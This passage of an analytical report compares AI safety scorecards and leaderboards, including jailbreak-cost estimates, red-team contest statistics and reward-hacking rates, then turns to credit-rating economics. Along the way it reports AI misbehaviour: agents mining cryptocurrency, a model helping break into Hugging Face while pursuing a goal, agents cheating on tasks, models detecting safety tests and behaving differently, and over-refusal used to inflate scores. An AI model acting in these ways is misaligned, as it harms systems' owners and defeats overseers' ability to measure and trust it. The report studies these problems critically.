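The index also includes both allegations and admitted facts. Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty targets, succeeding in a few cases. Alibaba's researchers likewise reported that the company's agent had mined cryptocurrency. But courts have yet to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to a teenager's death, as lawsuits against OpenAI allege. Waiting for rulings would leave most incidents out of the index for years, while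 counting every complaint would penalise whichever company people sue most. The institute reports the companies' replies and lets the reviewers judge.

The company's response counts in the same grade as the harm, and there is no formula for weighing one against the other. OpenAI's entry on the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, shows the difficulty. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account eight months earlier but did not notify the police, although its own employees had reportedly recommended it. The suspect opened a second account and later killed eight people. Afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive apologised, and the company loosened its criteria for contacting the police and promised Canadian law enforcement a direct point of contact. A reviewer might give OpenAI credit for these reforms or see them as proof that the earlier rules were inadequate.

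DeepSeek's database raises a similar but smaller puzzle. Security researchers at the firm Wiz found more than a million exposed records, including users' chats. DeepSeek took the important step of securing the database within about half an hour of their first attempt to contact it, but it never replied to them and told the public nothing.

The entries also don't account for how many people use each product. ChatGPT has far more users than most of its rivals, so a longer list of tragedies does not show that it is more dangerous per user. Evidence collection ended six weeks before the first of the summer 2026 break-ins became public, so the reviewers could not have known about them, although several had already happened.

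### How far an incident can move the score

Because the six domains count equally, a full grade in Current Harms changes a company's total by one sixth of a point. If every reviewer had given xAI an A in Current Harms, its total would have risen to at most 1.32, the same as Meta's. With a zero in that domain, Anthropic would still have scored about 2.2, enough for second place.

The new incidents indicator is one of nine in the Current Harms domain. If a reviewer weights all nine equally, moving from an F to an A on incidents raises the domain grade by 0.44 points and the total by 0.07. By comparison, Anthropic's total is 0.38 points higher than OpenAI's. Reviewers may give incidents more weight, and the institute reports that documented harms lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong test results. Even so, the Current Harms grade rose for four companies in the edition that introduced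 the indicator, including OpenAI, which has the longest list of incidents.

Half of the total comes from Safety Frameworks, Governance and Information Sharing, three domains that depend heavily on what a company has published. That weighting suits the institute's interest in disasters that have not happened yet, because plans are the best evidence available about them. Readers who want to know which company's products have hurt people would do better to ignore the overall grade and look at the Current Harms row, where Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than Meta.

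### What companies say and what they leave out

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It cannot assess how well a company guards its models' weights, because companies rarely disclose this. It also warns that it may undervalue a company's safety culture by focusing on documents, and that safety tests and recorded incidents probably understate the extent of harm. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

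When a company publishes nothing, reviewers have to decide how to interpret that. In Governance & Accountability, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that none of the three had a reported case of retaliation against a whistleblower. Alibaba did have one, against an employee who had reported a sexual assault, yet it received a higher grade, a D-. Other evidence may justify the difference.

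Penalizing silence makes sense because, if missing evidence counted as neutral, a company with something to hide would gain by saying nothing, just as it can gain by hiding an incident. The drawback is that an F may mean "unsafe" or only "unknown". A scorecard could keep the penalty and still flag the grades that rest on missing evidence.

Companies also stay silent for different reasons in different countries. American companies often make voluntary safety commitments, whereas Chinese companies mostly answer to regulators and to standards that the government has issued or drafted. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law so that they do not mistake a lack of voluntary commitments for indifference to safety. Reviewers still criticized Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for deferring to the government on the most extreme risks, which they called "complete passivity".

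Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can adapt and equip with their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The objection has some force, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a company that releases its weights can hardly do. But companies earn credit under another indicator for releasing weights, because customers can then run the model privately. Openness also cannot explain most of Mistral's result, since the maker of an open model can still publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and answer a survey.

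The evidence can contain mistakes. Alibaba did not return the survey, but its incident entry cites detailed survey answers about emergency drills and a round-the-clock duty roster. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which did return the survey and which the institute praises elsewhere for "meaningful incident-response infrastructure". If so, reviewers may have credited the wrong company. With nine companies and 37 indicators, the index needs 333 accurate entries twice a year.

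### Reviewers' discretion and the institute's own campaign

Two careful reviewers can read the same evidence and disagree by a whole grade if they weight it differently. Suppose a company deserves a B for safety tests and a D for incidents. A reviewer who gives the tests three quarters of the weight arrives at 2.5 grade points, and one who gives them a quarter arrives at 1.5. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how often reviewers disagree or by how much.

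Averaging reduces the effect of any one reviewer's opinion but doesn't remove it. If all seven reviewers grade a domain, one of them can move a company's total by 0.024 by changing one grade by a full letter. OpenAI was only 0.02 short of a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba are 0.01 apart and should count as tied. Differences between the tiers are much more reliable, since Google DeepMind is 0.69 ahead of Meta.

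A more serious charge is that the institute is not neutral. Axios points out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes several prominent people who share its concerns. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Strong views about AI are not a financial conflict, and the panel volunteered its time, so its members don't depend on fees from the companies they rate. But a panel that already believes companies are heading for disaster will probably be harsh in grading their plans to avoid it.

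A rough check using the published figures suggests that this affects grades across the industry much more than the companies' ranking. Existential Safety is the domain closest to the institute's campaign, and no company got more than a D+ in it. Without that domain, every company's score would rise or stay about the same. Anthropic would score between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-, so the widely reported finding that no company beat a C+ depends on including Existential Safety. In the ranking, only Z.ai and Alibaba, which were already almost level, could swap places.

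Two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing are harder to defend. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Kulp reports in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) that the institute itself had recruited public figures to sign that statement. With equal weights, moving from an F to an A on both indicators would add 0.13 to a company's total. A company can reasonably oppose the ban and still run its products safely, so an independent leaderboard that used these grades would also be adopting the institute's policy position.

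### Whether military work is misconduct

The July index was the first to include an indicator on whether AI companies work for armies. People disagree about whether they should, whereas almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not encourage a teenager's suicide. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all abandoned earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

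Anthropic's record shows why conduct is hard to grade. It began supplying Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir in late 2024. In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use, insisting on bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time it had done so to an American company. OpenAI, meanwhile, agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and added wording against domestic surveillance after a public backlash.

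On 28 February a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and reportedly killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Press reports suggested that Claude might have played a role as part of a military targeting system. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied this. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such a use would not break the company's rules because a human had made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's research for the index, told Krishan that this exposed a flaw in those rules, which restrict types of use rather than outcomes.

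The institute says its reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, whose engagements they called "questionable". Written comments were optional, so other companies may have lost marks without an explanation. On the published record, however, the panel singled out Anthropic, which had given up a contract over its limits. It made no comparable criticism of Mistral, which earns 10–15% of its revenue from defence and whose chief executive says decisions about deployment are "not our business". The Minab strike also appears under both the incidents and military use indicators, two of the nine in Current Harms, so a reviewer could count it twice. Anthropic still received the highest grade in that domain.

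One can argue for scoring military work without assuming that it is wrong. Mistakes in targeting kill people, and defence contracts may tempt a company to relax its safeguards. The companies that dropped their bans had also made public promises, and it is fair to grade whether they kept them. Companies counter that democracies need good tools to defend themselves, and Mistral's chief executive holds that a defence ministry has more legitimacy than a supplier to decide how to use them. A scorecard will not settle that dispute among readers in Washington, Paris and Beijing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that military use alone is no evidence that a model is unsafe.

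A leaderboard could avoid much of the trouble by grading only what people with different politics can check, such as whether a company has said which military uses it allows, whether it can find out what its customers did, and whether it kept its word. Amodei's answer about Minab would count against Anthropic on the second criterion, whatever one thinks of the war. The leaderboard could then list whether a company does military work at all, without grading it, and let buyers judge.

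### Other scorecards of AI companies

Three other projects overlap with the index, but none covers as much. The nonprofit SaferAI rates how well companies' published frameworks manage risk, and it last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute borrows SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the index's Safety Frameworks domain, so SaferAI's ratings are not an independent check on the index, though the institute's reviewers set the grades.

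AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluates in technical detail what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. The institute says the project was last updated in September 2025. For the index, the institute used the project's record of companies' safety research and had to add the newer work itself. The project shows how quickly a conduct table goes out of date if one person stops maintaining it.

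Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades how much companies disclose about their models, from training to use, without judging whether what they disclose is safe. This is a narrower question than the AI Safety Index asks, and it can be answered with less judgment. A company that openly described a reckless practice should score well on transparency, but the institute's reviewers would have to decide how far its openness made up for the recklessness. The institute mentions only the transparency index's 2023 and 2024 editions, but Stanford HAI has also reported results for 2025.

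### Whether the grades changed anything

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said more than half of them now answer it, after little interest at first. Cumming (2025) likewise called participation by five companies a win for transparency in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of its December edition. But the number of companies answering stayed at five, out of eight in December and nine in July, as Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

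Meta is the company most likely to have responded to its grade. In December the institute advised it to complete the survey and disclose more. By July it had done so, had published a fuller safety framework, and was the only company whose overall score had risen. But Meta might have made the same changes without being graded, because its leadership had changed in the meantime and legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were pushing several companies to write fuller frameworks.

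Whistleblower policies raise the same difficulty. Tegmark told Kulp that Google's greater openness about its policy was an example of progress. Anthropic promised in December to publish its policy soon and had done so by July. Both changes fit the index's criteria. But California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, took effect in January 2026, and a company preparing to comply would have had to review its policy anyway. No company has publicly said it changed a practice because of a grade.

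The more demanding recommendations had less effect. In December the institute urged Anthropic and OpenAI to replace vague thresholds for dangerous capabilities with measurable ones, and in July it had to repeat the advice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had once promised to pause on its own, but Nong told Krishan that under its newer policy it will only consider pausing if its competitors do the same. Among the eight companies in both editions, the average score fell from 1.56 to 1.39. A stricter panel could explain part of the fall, and scores might have fallen further without the index, but the figures don't support the claim that public grades are improving conduct.

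One would expect roughly this if companies respond to a scorecard by doing whatever is easiest. The institute partly encourages that response, because its website presents its recommendations as ways for companies to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort", although some of them, such as restoring a promise to pause, would take much more. Chinese companies and Mistral gained some credit in Safety Frameworks for signing general commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Such steps can still be useful, since a published promise gives employees and regulators something to hold a company to, but they are weak evidence of how the company behaves.

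Reviewers compared companies' policies with their practice where they could. They gave Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable marks, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbade a former employee to criticise it.

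## Safety leaderboards that test models

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers mostly graded documents, so they had little to assess when a company published few of them. Anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour without the company's help, and several organisations now do this and rank the results. These organisations score individual models, so their results would fit into a capability table more easily than a company's grade.

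### What the Artificial Analysis Safety Index measures

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 covers 56 models and combines five evaluations. Artificial Analysis adapted four of them from public tests named FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, OR-Bench and Iris Safety. FORTRESS, by the data company Scale AI, covers risks to national security and public safety. CyberSecEval covers help with cyberattacks, and OR-Bench measures over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth itself to test whether a model keeps refusing when the user tries common techniques for getting around refusals.

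The index pairs harmful and harmless requests within each type of harm, and its score is a mean of the two success rates that gives more weight to refusals. In its simplest form, such a mean is

score = *w* × (share of harmful requests refused) + (1 − *w*) × (share of harmless requests answered)

with *w* above ½. As an invented example, let *w* be two thirds. Model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones, which gives it 95.3. Model B refuses 90% and answers 99%, which gives it 93. Now suppose that each model receives a million requests and that 1% of them are harmful. Model A answers 800 fewer harmful requests than Model B but turns away 89,100 more harmless ones, or about 111 for each harmful answer it prevents. That might be a good bargain if the requests concern nerve agents and a terrible one if they concern password security.

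Artificial Analysis avoids most of this difficulty by starting with harms that nearly everyone condemns. The first version of its index covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. This avoids disputes like the one over military work in the AI Safety Index.

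But some of the omissions are not matters of judgment. Tests for sycophancy, malicious tool calls (in which an agent uses its tools to do harm) and non-consensual sexual imagery, the subject of the Grok scandal, are planned for a future version. The launch article cites recent incidents in which models pursued their goals "persistently and resourcefully" with harmful side effects, yet the first version tests only how models answer requests and does not score incidents. A model could therefore break into a company's systems and keep its full score.

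Manipulation may also be less of a grey area than the omission suggests. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied with the most extreme requests. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request in the evaluation without having to be tricked. Few people would consider the right response to such requests subjective.

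### How the index treats open-weight models

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services, so any filters the maker has added can improve the results. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers. It aims to simulate what a motivated attacker would face, since someone who downloads a model can leave out the filters, which a customer of a closed model cannot do.

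Comparing models on their own can be unfair for a business. A bank that buys an open-weight model usually wants to know how the whole system behaves with its own filters in place. Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for such companies in October. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents this guidance as a set of controls as well as evaluations. A bank that follows it might run an open-weight model quite safely even if the model scores poorly on a leaderboard.

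However, the index may understate the misuse risk of open-weight models. Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark in which Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails in versions that people had modified to stop them refusing. A determined attacker would use a modified version, but Artificial Analysis tests the original.

Other testers have found a wide safety gap between closed and open models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a harmful answer 44% of the time. Every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst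 in tests of how models behave as autonomous agents.

Artificial Analysis plots its safety scores against its Intelligence Index instead of merging them. Buyers can look for a model that does well on both, and nobody has to decide how to weigh refusals against capability. The drawback is that the safety scores don't affect the capability ranking, which gets the publicity.

### The cost of getting past a model's safeguards

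FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, runs a leaderboard that estimates how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines elements of known attacks on AI models, and it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. An attack counted only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, which rules out one-off successes.

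| Model | Estimated cost of a reliable attack |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably above $14,000 |

A dollar figure is easier to interpret than a score out of 100 because readers can compare it with what different attackers can afford. Almost anyone can afford $58, but $14,000 would deter a casual attacker, though not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

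The low and high figures are different kinds of estimate. If an attacker tries attacks at random, the average cost of finding one that works is the cost per attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. At 10 cents an attempt and one success in 580, that would be $58. If no attack works, the tester can give only a lower limit, which normally rises with the number of attacks tried. The $14,000 therefore presumably reflects how much testing FAR.AI did as well as how well the two models resisted, so it cannot show which model is safer.

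FAR.AI calls its estimates optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from what worked found about ten times as many reliable attacks. FAR.AI also tested only a selection of attacks. The ranking between the two pairs of models is much more certain than any of the dollar amounts, because the pairs differ by more than a hundredfold.

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. The standard lists attacks that every leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that at least one developer already defends against in a released product, so a company that falls short can't claim that the problem is unsolved. Meeting the standard does not certify a model as secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet it.

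A minimum standard suits this kind of harm better than a ranking. If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will try another, so the danger depends mostly on the least-defended capable model within reach. Making the best-defended model even harder to break might win first place but would do little for public safety. Bringing Grok 4.5 up to its rivals' level would do much more. Attackers can use a public table of weak models to choose which to try first, but they could find this out themselves for $58.

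### Rates of failure and an average of risks

Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI models, reports failure rates for specific kinds of misconduct in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. The tests of chemical and biological safeguards measure the chance that a single attempt gets past them. The test of reward hacking measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

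| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The reward-hacking test measures something closer to deployment conduct than a refusal test does, because nobody asks the agent to do anything wrong. Cheating rates differ widely, even between models from the same company. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

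A small failure rate per attempt can be misleading, because attackers try more than once. GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts, so an attacker would need 50 independent attempts for an even chance of getting past them at least once. Against Gemini 4 Neon, the attacker would need 12. A persistent attacker would eventually get past either model's safeguards unless the company noticed the attempts and closed the account.

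Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models whose names they do not know. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to what either a novice or an expert could do, and it would change if different people entered.

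The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, combines results into one number. Its Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the tests measure:

- willingness to answer biology questions with dangerous uses
- resistance to attacks on safeguards
- overconfidence on hard academic questions
- giving false answers under pressure
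- strategic deception in text-based scenarios
- harmful actions in text-based adventure games

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score in late 2025, at 33.6, which is not a probability. If the six tests count equally, a model improves its index by 5 points when it becomes 30 points less overconfident about exam questions, the same gain as when it becomes 30 points less willing to help with dangerous biology. Few people would consider the two improvements equal. Someone who wants to know about biological risk has to look at the biology test alone.

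### A leaderboard that merges safety and capability

Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, went a step further and ranked models by a composite of safety and capability. The first release tested 26 models on 57 sets of safety prompts, including some that measure over-refusal. With safety *x* and capability *y* both between 0 and 1, the composite score is

score = 1 − √( ((1 − *x*)² + (1 − *y*)²) / 2 )

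If each model is a point on a chart of safety against capability, the formula measures how far the point is from the perfect corner, where both scores are 1. Li and colleagues rejected a simple average because it rewards a gain in one score equally whether or not the other is low. They also rejected the root mean square, √((*x*² + *y*²)/2), which actually favours lopsided models. These invented cases show the difference:

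| Safety | Capability | Simple average | Root mean square | Libra score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

The formula penalises imbalance, so the model with 0.5 and 0.9 scores lower than the one with 0.7 on both. But high capability can still make up for poor safety. The model in the last row gets 0.5 for safety and still scores higher than a model with 0.6 on both.

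The formula also gives more credit for improving whichever score is lower, which may be capability. A small gain in safety is worth (1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*) times as much as the same gain in capability. For a model that scores 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for capability, the ratio is 5, so its maker has good reason to work on safety. For a model that scores 0.75 and 0.4, the ratio is about 0.4, so improving capability raises its ranking score more. In the first release, the models' average safety scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.90, and their capability scores from roughly 20 to 90 out of 100. Many weaker models would probably have climbed faster by becoming more capable, which is not what a safety leaderboard should encourage.

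### Training for the test

Over-refusal is the crudest way to raise a safety score, and most new evaluations include harmless requests to detect it. These checks can become too easy to be useful. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard uses XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* now marks the test as saturated, meaning most models do so well that it no longer distinguishes between them.

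Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues introduced *HELM Safety* (2024) to apply the same tests to every major model. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate the best models. HELM Safety ran five benchmarks on 24 models. A year later, much of it was saturated. Only one of the five benchmarks, HarmBench, still separated leading models clearly, according to Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). HarmBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

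| Model | HarmBench | Average of the other four tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

HarmBench accounts for about four fifths of the overall gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 failed 60% of the time on HarmBench, and GPT-5 failed 2%. Anyone who saw only the overall scores in the last column might think Grok 4 was just slightly less safe than its rivals.

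Models that score well on standard tests can also be weak under attack. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) evaluated seven models with ordinary benchmarks and known attacks, and covered 18 languages. The models did well on the benchmarks but much worse under attack. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, found that three open-weight models often refused in their visible answers although their reasoning contained the forbidden material. A benchmark that grades only the answer would pass these responses, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning.

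Developers can also train for a public test. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) appeared on the day the Safety Index launched and describes extra training that made NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models safer in four risk areas. Scale AI also wrote FORTRESS, one of the tests in the index. *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) explains that for risks that had no public test, Scale AI built new tests, measured Nemotron on them, and then trained it to do better.

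Training a model for a safety test is fine if it teaches the model to handle dangerous requests in general, and a public ranking is supposed to encourage such work. It is a problem if the model learns only to recognise the test's kind of question, as the Cohere models learned Arena's kind of prompt without becoming more knowledgeable. The score would rise equally in both cases. Testers could distinguish the two cases with a new set of private questions, using Nemotron's poor result in Gray Swan's November contest as a baseline.

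Developers may be able to improve safety without taking much effort away from capability. Scale AI reports that each round of its safety training needed little computing power and that the models kept their general abilities. The company sells this training, so it has a motive to say that it takes few resources. But if the company is right, a modest reward for safety scores might be enough to change what developers do.

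Leaderboard operators differ in how they protect their questions. Gray Swan keeps its items private. Libra-Leaderboard planned to use a new sample of prompts every quarter and publish the old ones. Four of the five evaluations in the Safety Index adapt public tests, whereas only three weeks earlier Artificial Analysis (2026) had raised the share of private data in another of its rankings, the Decision Index, from 25% to 45%, partly, it said, to prevent gaming. It also dropped a safety test, WildGuardTest, because it was saturated. The Safety Index will probably need the same changes before long.

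### When safety scores follow capability

A safety score can also rise simply because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) summarised each model's results on standard capability tests in a single number and checked how closely its results on safety tests followed that number. Many followed it closely, including results on well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgment. A laboratory could therefore present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

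A model can improve its score on the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index by knowing more, without being more honest about what it doesn't know. Suppose, to simplify, that the index's overconfidence test measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model that states 80% confidence and is right 20% of the time has a gap of 60 points. If its successor states the same confidence but is right 45% of the time, the gap shrinks to 35 points, and the Risk Index improves by about 4 points. Greater knowledge may worsen the score on other parts of the index, since a model that knows more virology has more dangerous information it could reveal.

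In a combined ranking, a safety score that rose with capability would count capability twice. It would increase the reward for capability without giving laboratories more reason to work on conduct. Leaderboard operators can check for this by calculating the correlation between safety and capability scores, as Ren and colleagues did, and publishing it beside the safety score.

Later results suggest that refusal and attack tests mostly measure something other than capability. Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at its launch, yet it had the lowest HarmBench score of the six models in the table above. Gemini 3 Pro was first on the Center for AI Safety's capability rankings in late 2025 and ninth on its Risk Index. Claude Opus 4.5 was second on capability and first on the Risk Index. Grok 4.5 was only five points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, but the estimated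 costs of breaking their safeguards differed by a factor of more than 200. None of these comparisons covers enough models to give a reliable correlation, but they show that a laboratory can build a very capable model with weak safeguards, which capability rankings alone would not reveal.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in the test than in use. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page carried a report from The Decoder that OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. The problem has affected top-ranked models for some time. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic noted in its own audit that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to recognise evaluations, and that model had the best score on the Risk Index.

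Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of real tasks and unrecognised tests, but never in tests they recognise. If one recognises half of its tests and the other recognises 90%, testers will measure misbehaviour rates of 5% and 1%. The second model would look five times safer on a leaderboard, although the two are equally dangerous in use. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, their safety scores will improve even if their conduct in use does not.

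Whether a model can tell it is being tested matters much less for refusals than for agents on ordinary tasks. A request for help with a chemical weapon looks much the same from a tester or an attacker, so a model that refuses whenever it suspects a test will probably refuse the attacker too. An agent's test environment, however, may look artificial when a real customer's would not. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate of cheating is therefore harder to trust than its 1.4% failure rate on chemical safeguards.

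Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, as it apparently did in the exercise Anthropic modelled on the summer's break-ins. Testers therefore cannot assume that the true rate of misconduct is higher than the measured rate.

Records of real work, which Arena's Alignment Index uses, largely avoid the problem because the model is not in a test. But ordinary users rarely ask for help making nerve agents, so their sessions provide little evidence about rare and very serious harms. For those, testers have to write the requests themselves and make them as realistic as they can.

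### Whether safety scores predict incidents

A safety score is most useful to a buyer or regulator if models with better scores cause fewer incidents for the same amount of use. None of these leaderboards counts incidents in its scores, so comparing the scores with incident rates would be an independent check on them.

Two cases from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether safety scores predict deployment conduct. In October 2025, Grok 4 had the lowest HELM Safety score of the six models above, and about three months later Grok was producing millions of sexualised images. Anyone who took the low score as a warning about xAI would have been right, though HELM Safety tests text and the harm came from images.

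GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model can do well in security tests and still behave dangerously. On 29 July 2026, FAR.AI announced that the model had withstood every attack in its tests. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that the same model had helped to break into Hugging Face. FAR.AI had tested whether outsiders could misuse the model with its safeguards on, while the break-in happened when the model pursued a goal during an internal test. A buyer could easily assume that first place on a security leaderboard covers both risks.

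MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which grades chatbots on safety, gives some reasons why its scores may not reflect how safe a chatbot is in actual use. Its prompts are artificial rather than recorded from real malicious or vulnerable users, and it does not test sustained interactions. A model could earn a good grade and still harm someone over weeks of conversation, a kind of harm that several lawsuits against chatbot makers allege.

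A proper study would compare safety scores with incidents per million conversations or agent runs, but companies rarely publish how much people use each model. Even with that data, a study of ten models would need a correlation of about 0.65 or more between the safety and incident rankings to make chance an unlikely explanation. Serious incidents are also so rare that most models would have none.

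Researchers could start with lesser misconduct, which is common enough to count. Arena's Alignment Index already counts it in real agent sessions, and Gray Swan has tested 20 models for cheating. If all 20 were also in Arena's ranking, a correlation of about 0.45 between the two sets of results would be enough to suggest that Gray Swan's test predicts how agents behave in real sessions.

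## Credit ratings and who pays the rater

Arena sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks, and other AI evaluators also have ties to the industry. Credit-rating agencies have worked under a similar arrangement for half a century. Under this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, the company that sells a bond pays the agency that rates it. Economists have studied how issuer-pays affects ratings far more closely than anyone has studied the finances of AI leaderboards.

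### What a credit rating claims

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its issuer is the company or government that borrows the money. A credit rating is an opinion about how likely the issuer is to default, or fail to pay what it owes on time, and how much investors would recover if it did. S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA down to D, and Moody's uses a similar one. Bonds rated BBB or better count as "investment grade", and the rest as speculative or "junk".

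Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, 2011). *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites one possible explanation, which is that photocopiers let investors share ratings cheaply, so few had a reason to subscribe. Issuers would pay because a good rating lets them borrow at lower interest, and everyone else could then read the rating for free. By 2008 S&P was charging corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, or about $212,500 for a $500 million bond.

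The law gave credit ratings a force that no AI leaderboard has. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating agencies' manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings from agencies it recognised to set how much capital brokers must hold. Rules for insurers, pension funds and money market funds also came to depend on ratings. A bond that fell below investment grade therefore lost many of its buyers, whatever they thought of it.

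*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, an economics paper, argues that rules tying banks' capital requirements to ratings have probably distorted ratings more than who pays for them has. A bank that may hold less capital against a AAA security has a reason to want that rating even if it is wrong. When the seller also prefers a generous rating, neither side wants a strict rater.

### Shopping for the best rating

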